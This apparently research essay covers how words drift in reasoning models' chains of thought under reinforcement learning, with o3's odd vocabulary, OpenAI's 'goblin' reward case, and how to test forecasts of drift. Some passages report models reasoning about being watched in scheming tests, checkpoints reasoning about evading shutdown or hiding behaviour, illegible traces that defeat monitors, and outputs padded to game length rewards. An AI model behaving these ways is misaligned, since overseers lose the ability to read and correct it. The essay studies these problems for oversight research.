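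Labellers could sort a sample of uses by whether the model changes its plan, confirms it with a check, or does neither. The second group matters because a successful check is useful even when the plan stays the same. Combining each group's share with word counts, as with "watchers", would show whether uses in the third group have grown faster than the rest.

Repetition could inflate those counts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, inserting one "wait" into a trace made the word about a hundred times more probable at later positions. This is another reason to count the traces that contain a word, or only its first use in each trace.

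Prompting a model to reconsider can still change its answers. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the smallest model try each mathematics problem again after a cue beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider", accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. The extra pass may have helped regardless of the wording, so attributing the gain to "wait" would require a comparison with a neutral cue. The result does show that a model can benefit from reconsidering, even if its unprompted changes of course seldom help.

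### Did "disclaim" and "marinade" become discourse markers?

This predictor doesn't fit o3's best-known words, which aren't discourse markers in ordinary English. "Disclaim" is a verb, and "marinade" and "vantage" are usually nouns. Someone using discourse markers to forecast drift would have picked "wait" and "so" and missed all three.

The odd words might have taken on the role of discourse markers during training. One of the six causes 1a3orn lists is that odd words help the model drop a stale line of thought, roughly as "anyway" does in conversation. The published fragments allow a rough check of this, and researchers with access to the full traces could check it properly.

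Discourse markers tend to come at the start of a sentence or clause. To check whether the odd words are used the same way, a researcher could measure how often each one follows a full stop, a line break or a dash, and compare that with "wait" and with ordinary nouns. In "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim", the word after each dash is "they", and "vantage" and "disclaim" come where a verb would.

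"Marinade" nearly always comes at the end of the stock phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Once the model has written the first three words, the fourth is presumably close to certain, so its entropy would be low. The whole phrase might work as a discourse marker, with the fork at its first word. "Marinade" would then be more like a word ending, the kind of token with the lowest entropy in Qwen3-8B's traces.

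The other check is to delete or replace the word. Deleting a discourse marker usually leaves a complete sentence, and another marker can often replace it. "They can inspect vantage of conversation" no longer works as a sentence without "vantage", and "view" is a much better replacement than "so". In "But we also disclaim—they can't see internal reasoning", the best replacement is a verb such as "note". That is a little closer to a discourse marker, because "we note" can introduce a new point without adding much to it. No replacement for "marinade" stands out, and deleting it from the stock phrase leaves the phrase just as obscure.

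A model could make this check less subjective. The researcher would replace an odd word with a discourse marker and then with an ordinary noun or verb, and calculate how likely the model finds the next 50 tokens of the original trace in each case:

score = log P(next 50 tokens | marker) − log P(next 50 tokens | noun or verb)

A positive score, averaged over many uses and several replacements, would suggest that the word works as a discourse marker. The researcher should also run the test on known markers and nouns, because *Sparse but Critical* found that even words that seem interchangeable to a reader can lead a model to different continuations.

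Even clear evidence that discourse markers are most at risk would not help predict the drift of words like "marinade". It was presumably an ordinary cooking term in the base model, so nobody measuring its role before training would have identified it as at risk. If it later became a discourse marker, that change was part of the drift. A forecast could use the new role only if early checkpoints showed the word taking it on before its count began to rise.

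## How much depends on the reward, the tasks, inherited text and chance?

Some causes of drift may have little to do with the word itself. A reward can favour a kind of wording, and some tasks need words that others don't. A model can also pick up vocabulary from text that an earlier model wrote, or a word can spread by chance.

### The reward that spread "goblin"

The best-documented case of a reward promoting a word comes from a chatbot's answers, not from reasoning traces. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit largely to "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select.

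After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was bigger with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

OpenAI's researchers then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. (This counts datasets, so it doesn't show how strong the preference was.)

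The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only to responses with it. Over training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the word's logit by about the same amount everywhere, since that multiplies any small probability by about the same factor.

Later models inherited the habit through their training data. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and says that reusing a model's outputs for training creates a feedback loop. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before anyone found the cause.

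The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI quotes include an instruction to use playful language but no mention of creatures. Someone reading them might have predicted more metaphors, but probably not goblins in particular. The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The reward therefore seems to have favoured a type of metaphor, while something else determined which creature words increased most. Base probability is a reasonable candidate, but nobody has published it for "goblin" and "frog" in playful metaphors.

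A developer could look for such preferences before training by swapping "goblin" for another image in an answer and scoring both versions. In the simplest RLVR, the two scores would be identical. OpenAI hasn't published the full set of rewards it used for o3, so they may include a hidden preference for some of o3's words.

### One model, different tasks

How often o3 uses its odd words depends on the task. According to a forum discussion of the published counts, the odd words were more common on science questions than in tests for scheming, and "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in web text. "Redwood" reached 350 uses per million tokens of reasoning in alignment tests.

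Subject matter could explain much of the use of "Redwood", since alignment tests give the model reason to think about safety researchers, but it can't explain "overshadow" in a chemistry problem. In one trace about the shape of a ring molecule, o3 wrote "Let's vantage illusions parted" between steps of ordinary chemistry.

Trace length might explain some of the difference. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist describes o3's typical traces on science questions as odd but readable at first and much stranger soon afterwards. If odd words never occurred in the first 2,000 tokens of a trace and made up 1% of the rest, they would make up 0.2% of a 2,500-token trace and 0.8% of a 10,000-token one. A task could therefore show four times the rate just because its traces are longer. Comparing tasks over the same stretch of the trace would remove this effect.

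OpenAI and Apollo Research, whose tests OpenAI used, saw elaborate reasoning about the test itself in only some scenarios. A forecast for "watchers" therefore needs to specify the tasks as well as the model, because the word could become much more common on some tasks and still be rare on average across all of them.

### Did safety training produce the loops?

Bronson Schoen, who worked on OpenAI's study of o3's checkpoints, thinks the most repetitive passages came from safety training. Before that stage, "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common, but loops such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the released model. This surprised him, because he had understood that safety training barely affected how readable the traces were.

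One commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* thinks the most likely cause of what happened to o3 was a stage of supervised fine-tuning in deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules. The commenter adds that other labs fine-tune on traces too, and that outsiders know too little about o3's case.

If Schoen is right, some of the best-known evidence for drift under reinforcement learning partly reflects later safety training. A forecast of the words that RLVR promotes should therefore be scored on the last checkpoint before safety training, because scoring it on the released o3 would give it credit for loops that safety training produced. The new meanings of "watchers" and "scoreboard" are more reliable evidence, since OpenAI observed them before any safety training.

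The order of the training stages may also matter. OpenAI, quoted in a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, says that models that had already had safety training also reasoned more about the reward process when given more capabilities training, though it hasn't studied this in depth. The observation concerns a topic, not particular words, but it suggests that safety training doesn't permanently set how a model reasons.

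### Words passed from model to model

GPT-5's published traces contain "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow", and the first two also appear in traces from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The later models either inherited the words from o3 or a common source, or developed them independently in separate training runs.

Suppose two models each end up with 20 odd words. If training draws each list at random from 2,000 equally suitable candidates, the chance that the lists share at least three words is about 0.1%. If there are only 100 suitable candidates, the chance is about 82%. Three shared words therefore suggest a common source, unless the properties of words greatly narrow the candidates. The calculation somewhat overstates the case for a common source, because readers looked in GPT-5 for words they already knew from o3.

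Reportedly, neither gpt-oss-120b nor the Qwen and DeepSeek models use these words. If the properties of words narrowed the choice to 100 candidates for every model, some of the words on o3's list should have turned up in these models too. Their developers may have hidden a shared tendency by training them on cleaned-up traces, but inheritance still looks more likely.

GPT-5 may share o3's odd text because it is a further-trained o3, or because the two share a base model. 1a3orn thinks OpenAI saved time by training the GPT-5 models largely on o3's traces. OpenAI could have filtered out the odd text first, though a strict filter would leave little to train on if nearly every o3 trace contains some. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of these explanations, but the goblin example shows that a verbal habit can spread through fine-tuning data.

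Some GPT-5 traces also contain pairs of quotation marks where a word should be, which o3's traces didn't. Two published GPT-5.2 traces contain none of o3's odd words, but two are too few to show that the words have gone.

Models also inherit wording from people. A forum analysis of DeepSeek-V3.2's traces on puzzles about the order of events named after animals found that the model dropped verbs and spaces and abbreviated the names as the traces went on. "Dog" is one token but "Dg" is two, and one abbreviated passage took 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the names were written out. The length penalty DeepSeek used in training therefore doesn't easily explain the abbreviations as an efficient new code.

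The model occasionally writes in Chinese, and one trace contains a phrase meaning "also don't know" in which the last character is wrong but sounds the same as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it almost certainly learned the error from human text. Forecasting drift therefore means measuring base probability in rough working notes as well as in polished prose, because a form that is rare in books may already be common in such notes.

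### How far luck can carry a word

A useless word, like "marinade" in the earlier example, does not become more common on average, but its frequency can still change a lot in a single run.

Take one position where the model writes "watchers" with probability p and "observers" otherwise, and where the choice doesn't affect the reward. Let η be the size of a training step and A the advantage of the attempt. Writing "watchers" raises its log-odds by 2ηA(1 − p), and writing "observers" lowers them by 2ηAp. These changes cancel on average, but not exactly in any one run. If σ is the typical size of the advantage (its root mean square), then

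typical change = 2ησ√(p(1 − p))

With ησ at 0.02, the log-odds typically change per update by 0.02 when p is 0.5, 0.012 when p is 0.9 and 0.004 when p is 0.99. The changes have no preferred direction, and they shrink as one word approaches certainty. After 10,000 updates from an even split, the log-odds would typically have moved by about 1.7, which makes the split roughly 85 to 15. Neither word is ever locked in, but over a very long run the model would spend most of its time strongly favouring one or the other, because the log-odds move so slowly there.

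The derivation assumes that training adjusts this position separately from all others, that each update uses one attempt, and that there is no clipping and no penalty for moving away from the base model. Averaging over many attempts reduces the random drift. If 100 traces in a round reach the position and training averages their updates, the typical change per round is a tenth of the figures above.

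Repetition of a word within a trace is one of two features of real training that should make luck matter more. If all uses of "watchers" share parameters, ten uses in one trace all push in the same direction, because they have the same advantage. Ten uses in ten separate traces would partly cancel, and the typical total would be only about a third as large.

The other is how GRPO scales the advantage. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, give the usual formula:

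A = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a tiny constant)

A successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only success in eight attempts, but 0.38 if it is one of seven successes. Training therefore reinforces the words in a lone success on a hard problem seven times as strongly, including any that appeared by chance.

The best way to test whether chance determines which word spreads is to repeat the training. If "watchers" becomes more common than "observers" in about half of the runs, the result is due to chance, but if this happens in nearly every run, something about the word, the base model or the setup must be causing it.

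### When the same odd tokens come back

The closest test of this kind is *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. The team trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1. They used GRPO, typically with 128 questions per step and five attempts at each, and trained a small set of added parameters rather than the full model. Most questions came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, or from Big-Math, which also includes harder ones.

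The team tested which training pressures make traces unreadable by varying the sampling temperature, the KL term and the answer length they rewarded. In some runs they also added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for less predictable text.

| Pressure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1.5 with an entropy bonus, on GSM8K | More and more odd tokens in several runs, with accuracy stable or rising |
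| Temperature | 1.3, or no entropy bonus, on GSM8K | Few or no odd tokens |
| Temperature | 1.5 without the bonus, about 64,000 Big-Math problems | Some odd tokens, even when later sampled at temperature 1 |
| Reward for diverging from the starting model | Standard or high temperature | Often a correct solution followed by a long string of junk |
| Reward for diverging from the starting model | Temperature 0.3 | Often readable throughout |
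| Length budget | 50 tokens on every problem | Mostly padding to exactly 50 tokens, with little real calculation |
| Length budget | Gradually reduced | About 180 tokens, generally readable, accuracy down from a peak of 80% to 47% |

A higher sampling temperature gives rare tokens more chances to appear. The program divides every logit by the temperature before computing probabilities, which raises the odds between two tokens to the power of 1/temperature. At a temperature of 1.5, odds of 1 to 100,000 become about 1 to 2,150. The unlikely token then appears roughly 46 times as often relative to the likely one, and training can reinforce it if the attempt succeeds. This fits the earlier argument that rare words have few chances to be reinforced.

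The odd tokens were mostly fragments of code and foreign text, unlike o3's English words. Several, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate", "-ves" and two Chinese fragments, appeared in multiple runs with different random seeds. Luck alone can't plausibly explain the overlap, because two runs that each picked 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 would share 0.02 tokens on average.

That is encouraging for prediction, but the runs also started from the same model and used similar questions and settings. The post doesn't report how many runs shared each token. The untrained model may already produce "Schedulers" unusually often at a temperature of 1.5, in which case training merely kept that tendency. Sampling from the untrained model at the same temperature would check this.

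The team similarly suggests checking how probable the recurring tokens are in the base model, and whether the base model responds strangely to them, as models do to glitch tokens. This would directly test whether base probability predicts which words drift, and it would take little work because the runs already exist.

The odd tokens didn't seem to help with the problems. The reasoning needed for the answer remained readable around them, and the team concluded that the models had learned to ignore them. The team also suggested that a token from an unrelated context may be easier to ignore than an ordinary word, which would affect the following text more. If so, "vantage" in an English sentence should be harder for a model to ignore than a piece of JavaScript.

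Some of the odd tokens replaced names or words that introduce a step. In a problem about walnut trees, one sentence began "FFFFFF need to find" instead of "I need to find" or "Next, I need to find". Openings like these are typical forks, so it may have been possible to predict where an odd token would appear, even if not which one.

The length-budget results don't support the idea that o3's words are a form of compression. Under tight budgets, models guessed, padded or lost accuracy without developing a shorthand that worked. The team acknowledges that larger models or better reward functions might produce one.

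Asking for longer traces might be riskier. In a comment on *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, another researcher described training a small Qwen model on prediction markets. Its traces kept getting shorter, so he added a penalty for straying from a target length. A target of about 600 tokens gave normal text, 1,000 gave strange text, and about 1,600, the traces' original length, gave gibberish. The gibberish appeared sooner at higher temperatures. He inferred that a model forced to write more than it needs produces harmless filler. He had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but such filler is a plausible way for a word like "marinade" to spread.

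### Sixty-four tokens without meanings

Ramji and colleagues removed most differences between words by creating a new vocabulary. They added 64 tokens with random embeddings and no meaning to existing models, and trained the models to reason in sequences of up to 128 of these tokens instead of in English. Each new word was a single token, and none had a history in human text, more than one sense or a role as a discourse marker.

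At first, a program inserted the new tokens uniformly at random. The models then had three rounds of warm-up training on written-out reasoning and their own sequences, followed by a million episodes of reinforcement learning. By the end, a few tokens were very common and most were rare, roughly following a power law as word frequencies do in human languages. The token labelled F was used far more than any other.

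So a very uneven vocabulary can develop even when the words start out with no meaningful differences. Some of the unevenness was already present after the warm-up, before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then widened F's lead but also brought some neglected tokens into use.

F may have become dominant because it became useful. Shuffling the tokens in each trace cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 82.8%, about the level of the original model, so the order of the tokens carried information. Another token might have taken the same role with a different random start. Repeating the training with new random embeddings would show whether F becomes dominant again, and whether anything about its initial embedding could have predicted that.

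Unlike these tokens, real words have a history of use, which should make the outcome less arbitrary. But if two words could both fill a role, the first to do so may keep it.

### Which model families drift?

Comparing models from different companies should show how far drift depends on the training recipe. The broadest such comparison, Jozdien's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, covers 14 models, including R1, R1-Zero (a version of R1 trained without the initial fine-tuning on readable examples), two Qwen models, and six of Anthropic's Claude models. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which R1 and R1-Zero were trained, almost never did.

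The faulty server makes the R1 result unreliable, so the comparison between R1 and its base model is unreliable too. In his reply to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jozdien added that the grader may have marked some text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. He thinks the Qwen results depend less on the server but isn't confident.

The study also found that QwQ, one of the Qwen models, gave 36% more incorrect answers when it had to answer from only the readable first part of its trace. This suggests the unreadable part helped the model answer correctly, though cutting a trace short could hurt accuracy regardless of what the removed text contained. Across 100 attempts at each question, legibility and correctness were almost uncorrelated (0.061), so illegible text doesn't seem to be a better way to reason.

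Another comparison comes from the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It cites measurements by Apollo Research of how many reasoning tokens used a non-Latin script:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens in non-Latin script |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% |
| A version of GPT-5.2 | 0.012% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% |

The rate of foreign words can vary widely even between models from one company, with GPT-5.3-Codex's rate 34 times that of GPT-5. These words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the model's reasoning had degraded into loops. A forecast that considers only English synonyms would miss this kind of drift.

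### Is drift the default?

Schoen argues that training on outcomes alone will change the meanings of words unless the developer acts to prevent it. His main evidence is o3 before safety training. He also points to the gibberish in Meta's Code World Model and to R1-Zero, whose traces were messy enough that DeepSeek added fine-tuning and a language reward to produce R1. He thinks the clear English in Claude's traces shows that Anthropic's training put pressure on them, deliberately or by accident.

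nostalgebraist and 1a3orn doubt that drift on o3's scale is normal. nostalgebraist has read traces from many families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, and finds all of them much closer to ordinary English than o3's. Some of these models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. He thinks readability depends on details of the setup and on the model's starting point. 1a3orn adds that o3 and the GPT-5 models are so closely related that they should count as one piece of evidence.

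nostalgebraist's main objection is that Schoen's view seems compatible with any observation. An unreadable trace counts in its favour, while a readable one can be put down to hidden countermeasures. He also notes that OpenAI's fine-tuning on traces seems to have made o3 less readable, so pressure on the trace doesn't reliably produce clear English. Schoen replies that this confuses two kinds of pressure, since fine-tuning on example traces is different from rewarding a model for how its traces look. He asks in turn what evidence would change his critics' minds.

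Outsiders can't easily find out which models were trained under such pressure, and developers don't always know at the time. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded traces during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic had a similar accident with several models. A readable trace from either company is therefore weak evidence about how traces develop without such pressure.

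The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Schoen mainly claims that words such as "watchers" change meaning, and he agrees that the released o3 is unusually degenerate. His critics mostly discuss unreadable text. 1a3orn wouldn't be surprised if models gave words like "watchers" a slightly more formal meaning, but doesn't consider that a new language. Both sides could be right if small changes of meaning are common and o3's loops are rare.

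o3's loops look like an exception on the evidence so far. We don't yet know whether changes of meaning are the default, because reading a few hundred traces from Qwen or Kimi wouldn't necessarily reveal them. Even OpenAI didn't find "scoreboard" easily, and no comparable study of another model family's checkpoints appears to exist.

A fair test would train an open base model on outcomes alone and label the senses of several hundred words at each checkpoint. Even this might not settle the dispute, because the training text of recent base models probably includes reasoning traces from earlier models, so both readable and odd traces could reflect inherited habits.

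## Building a forecast and scoring it

The training runs that could settle this dispute could also test a forecast of which words will drift, if the researcher writes it down before training starts. No one appears to have published such a forecast made from a base model, though the search was limited. Anyone with an open base model and enough computing time could make one.

### Before training starts

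Testing a forecast of drift requires a run in which words drift, so the first decision is which problems to train on. Sullivan and Koller used reinforcement learning to train three small base models on school mathematics, five times each with different random seeds. The Qwen base model could already solve many of the problems. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after an answer instead of inventing another question, and its traces stayed about as legible as those of a fine-tuned copy. The Llama and Gemma models solved fewer than a tenth of the problems at first, and reinforcement learning left their traces harder for other models to follow than fine-tuning did. The difference was smaller for Gemma, perhaps because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Three models are weak evidence, but they suggest choosing problems that the base model usually fails and sometimes solves.

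The base model then writes traces for those problems, and every word in them becomes a candidate. A word that never occurs in this sample but drifts later counts as a miss. This might have happened with o3's "autop", whose frequency started near zero.

For each candidate, the researcher records four properties, using only the base model:

- its average probability over its hundred likeliest positions
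- its number of tokens, with the leading space included
- how varied its uses are, as a stand-in for its number of senses
- the share of its uses in which it works as a discourse marker

The last property is a share because, as *Sparse but Critical* found, the same word can play different parts in different places.

The definition of drift must also be fixed before anyone sees the results. A word might count as risen if its log-odds increase by at least log 5 with a z-score above 4, and its share among its near-synonyms rises too. It might count as repurposed if a sense that made up less than 10% of its uses in the base model makes up more than half at the last checkpoint. Other cut-offs would work as well.

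*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and statistical methods predict the course of training runs. The researchers froze their main test sets with content hashes before evaluating any model. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. A researcher forecasting drift could likewise publish a hash of the candidate list, the definitions and the number of words to flag.

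Next, the researcher trains perhaps eight copies of the base model that differ only in seed. They use three to fit the forecast and don't open the traces from the other five until the forecast is final. Holding out half of the words as well is useful because a flexible method could otherwise memorise which words drifted in the first three runs.

### A regression on four properties

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several properties at once. If P is the probability that a word drifts, then

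log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁B + b₂T + b₃S + b₄D + b₅F + b₆(F × S)

B, T, S and D are the four properties. F is the word's frequency in the base model's traces. The formula includes it because common words tend to have more senses. The coefficients in the table are invented.

| Term | Unit | Coefficient | Effect on the odds of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, base probability | tenfold increase | 0.7 | × 2.0 |
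| T, tokens after the first | one token | −0.4 | × 0.67 |
| S, variety of uses | one standard deviation above average | 0.3 | × 1.35 for a word of average frequency |
| D, discourse role | from no uses to all uses | 1.1 | × 3.0 |
| F, frequency compared with the average word | tenfold increase | −0.5 | × 0.61 for a word of average variety |
| F × S, interaction | both of the above | 0.2 | changes the effect of S |

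The interaction lets the effect of variety depend on frequency. An extra standard deviation of variety would multiply the odds by 1.65 for a word ten times as common as average (from 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5), but by only 1.11 for a word a tenth as common. Hamilton and colleagues' formula for human language has no such interaction, so if traces follow the same pattern, b₆ should be close to zero and b₃ positive.

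A positive b₁ would mean that the chance to be reinforced matters more than the room to rise. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because words with mid-range B may drift most, and a straight line would miss that pattern. If so, an added B² term would have a negative coefficient. A negative b₂ would mean that one-token words drift more than longer words of the same probability and frequency, which the arithmetic of the basic training step doesn't predict. The coefficient b₄ compares discourse markers with other words that are equally common and equally likely.

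The coefficient for frequency partly reflects how easy drift is to detect. A rare word needs a much larger rise than a common one to reach a z-score of 4, so rare words will seem to drift less than they do.

The model could also overfit. If only about 20 words drift in each run, and they are mostly the same words across runs, the data can't determine seven coefficients very precisely. A penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero would help, and so would pooling runs from several base models.

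### Three baselines to beat

The simplest baseline is the regression refitted with only the base-probability terms, B and B². It may be hard to beat, since *Sparse but Critical* found that training mostly moves probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. If the full regression does no better, the other properties add nothing useful.

The second baseline is a list of the words that drifted in an earlier run, ranked by how far they rose. It requires no theory of why words drift. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* reports odd tokens that recurred across seeds, which suggests that this baseline could work well, at least for runs from the same base model. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues had language models predict training curves, showing them how related runs had turned out reduced the error in predicted loss by 39%.

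The third baseline ranks words by how much they have risen at the first few checkpoints. This is an easier task because it uses information that doesn't exist before training. But a developer who wants a list of words to watch may be willing to wait for the first hundred steps.

### Can early training predict the rest?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the early-rise baseline in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They took traces that the starting model had written for competition problems and tracked each token's log-probability during training. A straight line explained more than 70% of the variation for 60% to 74% of tokens, depending on the setup. "Wait" and "but" rose steadily, while "earlier" and "alternatively" fell.

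If a word's log-probability rises in a straight line, its probability grows by the same factor over every equal number of training steps. A word that went from 2 to 3 uses per million tokens in the first 100 steps would reach about 390 per million after 1,300 steps. The rise is hard to detect early, because distinguishing 3 uses per million from 2 with a z-score of 4 takes about 80 million tokens from each checkpoint, or 16,000 traces of 5,000 tokens.

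A line fitted to a whole run is a description, not a forecast, but Wang, Liu and colleagues made forecasts too. From two early checkpoints, they extrapolated the logits:

later logit = first logit + α × (second logit − first logit)

If the checkpoints are from steps 0 and 300 and the target is step 900, α is 3. In the reported tests, a model using extrapolated logits scored on average 4.2% higher, in relative terms, than the model produced by real training. This is an improvement in accuracy, but it also shows that the forecast was inexact, since a perfect one would have matched the trained model's score. The starting model also wrote all the traces for the linearity test, and it may never have written anything like "inspect vantage of conversation".

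Extrapolating the weights in the same way gives a complete model. With weights from steps 0 and 300, accuracy peaked at a target of about step 900 and fell for later targets. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also extrapolates from early weight changes, and its predicted models match or exceed fully trained ones on a mathematics test. A researcher could generate traces with such a model and count the words in them. This would be a tougher baseline than ranking words by their early rise, and nobody appears to have tried it.

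Early trends can also reverse. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave 76 prompts to successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They measured how many answers contained reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share was 38.2% just before reinforcement learning, 46.1% at step 200 and 17.1% at step 1,375. A straight line through the first two figures predicts about 92% at step 1,375. The share at step 175 was 34.2%, and using that figure instead of the one from step 200 gives a prediction of 7%.

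These figures are shares of answers, not word counts, and two judge models agreed on only 55% of the answers at step 200. Still, the early-rise baseline could easily go wrong in the same way if it relied on a single checkpoint.

Zhao and colleagues' results for rewards are a little more encouraging. They showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run and measured its skill as

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last observed value)

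with the ratio averaged over many runs. On the rewards of reinforcement-learning runs, the best language model scored 0.43, and the best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of the language model's advantage came from reading the experiment's description and code. A forecast of words might likewise improve if it used details of the reward and the tasks. But no method reliably picked out the runs that would fail, and a sudden late rise in gibberish might be just as hard to foresee.

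### Scoring when few words drift

Suppose that 20 of 20,000 candidate words drift in a held-out run. A forecast flags 200 words and catches 10 of the 20. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Drifted | Did not drift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 19,790 |

Precision, the share of flagged words that drifted, is 10/200, or 5%. Recall, the share of drifting words that the forecast flagged, is 10/20, or 50%. Only 0.1% of all candidates drifted, so the flagged words drifted 50 times as often as the average candidate. Someone monitoring traces would probably accept 190 false alarms to catch 10 real cases, since tracking 200 words takes little work.

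Overall accuracy is a useless score here because a forecast that flagged no words would be 99.9% accurate. This forecast classifies 19,800 of the 20,000 words correctly, which is 99%.

The area under the curve (AUC) can also mislead, though less obviously. It is the probability that a randomly chosen drifting word ranks above a randomly chosen stable word, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a forecast ranks 1,000 stable words first, then all 20 drifting words, then about 19,000 more stable words. Each drifting word outranks about 95% of the stable words, so the AUC is about 0.95, yet the top 200 words include no drifting words. The AUC is high because drifting words such as "marinade" rank above thousands of words that nobody would have put on a watch list.

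It is better to fix the list's length in the original forecast, then report precision and recall for that list and for each baseline at the same length. Beating chance means little, since a random list of 200 words would contain 0.2 drifting words on average.

Even a clear lead over a baseline may be luck. Suppose the forecast catches 10 words and base probability alone catches 6, with 5 words caught by both. The forecast then caught 5 words that the baseline missed, and missed 1 that the baseline caught. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the forecast would happen 11% of the time.

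### Errors that flatter a forecast

The easiest mistake is to choose the properties after seeing o3's words. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated properties, each true of half of all words, on the seven words in the table of o3's vocabulary. There is a 72% chance that at least one property fits six or more of them. Researchers can get ideas from those words, but a test needs words from a run that nobody consulted when choosing the properties.

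Counting related forms separately inflates the number of successes, as does counting each word of o3's stock phrase separately. If the 10 catches in the example included four forms of "overshadow", there would be only seven separate catches. The researcher should also keep related forms together when splitting the words into fitting and test sets. Otherwise the forecast could be fitted on "overshadow" and then get credit for predicting "overshadows".

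A model descended from the one used for fitting isn't a fair test either. Olmo 3.1 7B Think, for example, is Olmo 3 7B Think after about 1,850 more steps on the same data. Any word that had already drifted in the first model would probably still be common in the second, so the forecast would score well without predicting any new drift. Testing an o3 forecast on GPT-5 would have the same flaw if GPT-5 inherited o3's text. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping runs that branch off or resume from one another on the same side of the split between fitting and test data.

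A forecast of new meanings shouldn't get credit for words that only became more frequent, such as "marinade". If 15 of the 20 drifting words are of that kind, only the other five can count as correct predictions. New meanings and increased frequency need separate regressions and scores.

### How many seeds and model families?

Testing on held-out seeds helps show whether a forecast's advantage over a baseline could be due to chance. If the two were equally good, the forecast would win all three of its held-out runs one time in eight, but would win all five only one time in 32, or about 3%. Five held-out seeds are therefore a sensible minimum for a claim about one base model.

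More seeds can't show that the forecast works for other model families, because every run shares the same base model, tokenizer and pretraining text. For a general claim, each family counts as one observation, and the same arithmetic suggests using about five unrelated families. The researcher would fit the regression on four, forecast the fifth, and repeat until each family had been the test case. Three families would be too few to rely on, because in Sullivan and Koller's experiment one of the three behaved quite differently from the others.

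Sullivan and Koller also conclude from their seeds that the direction of drift is unpredictable. They had models from the other four seeds read part of a trace and guess its answer. For both Llama and Gemma, the reinforcement-learned models did worse on each other's traces than the fine-tuned models did on theirs. But outside models also did worse on the reinforcement-learned traces, and the gap was wider (0.24 against 0.17 for Llama, and 0.17 against 0.09 for Gemma, measured as the area between the legibility curves). The reinforcement-learned traces may therefore have been harder for any reader, rather than each run having developed its own language.

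The experiment also measured legibility rather than vocabulary, so comparing the lists of drifting words from different seeds would test the claim more directly. A forecast based on word properties gives the same list for every seed, so words that drift in only one run limit its accuracy.

### Which open models release checkpoints?

As of late 2026, Ai2's Olmo 3 family looks like the best public source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes a release of every stage, checkpoint and data point. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think*, users can load a checkpoint by its step number, such as step 1,375. Ai2's *Olmo 3 post training* lists intermediate checkpoints for the RL-Zero models too. These models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

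| Release | Starting point | Checkpoints | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Olmo 3 after two earlier stages of post-training | Alparslan and colleagues used 13, from step 50 to step 1,375 | Had already learned from other models' traces |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero 7B | Olmo 3 base model | Intermediate checkpoints for each domain | One base model |
| DeepScaleR, JustRL and Skywork-OR1-7B | Three reasoning models built on Qwen | Wang, Liu and colleagues collected intermediate checkpoints from all three | One family, with reasoning already trained in |
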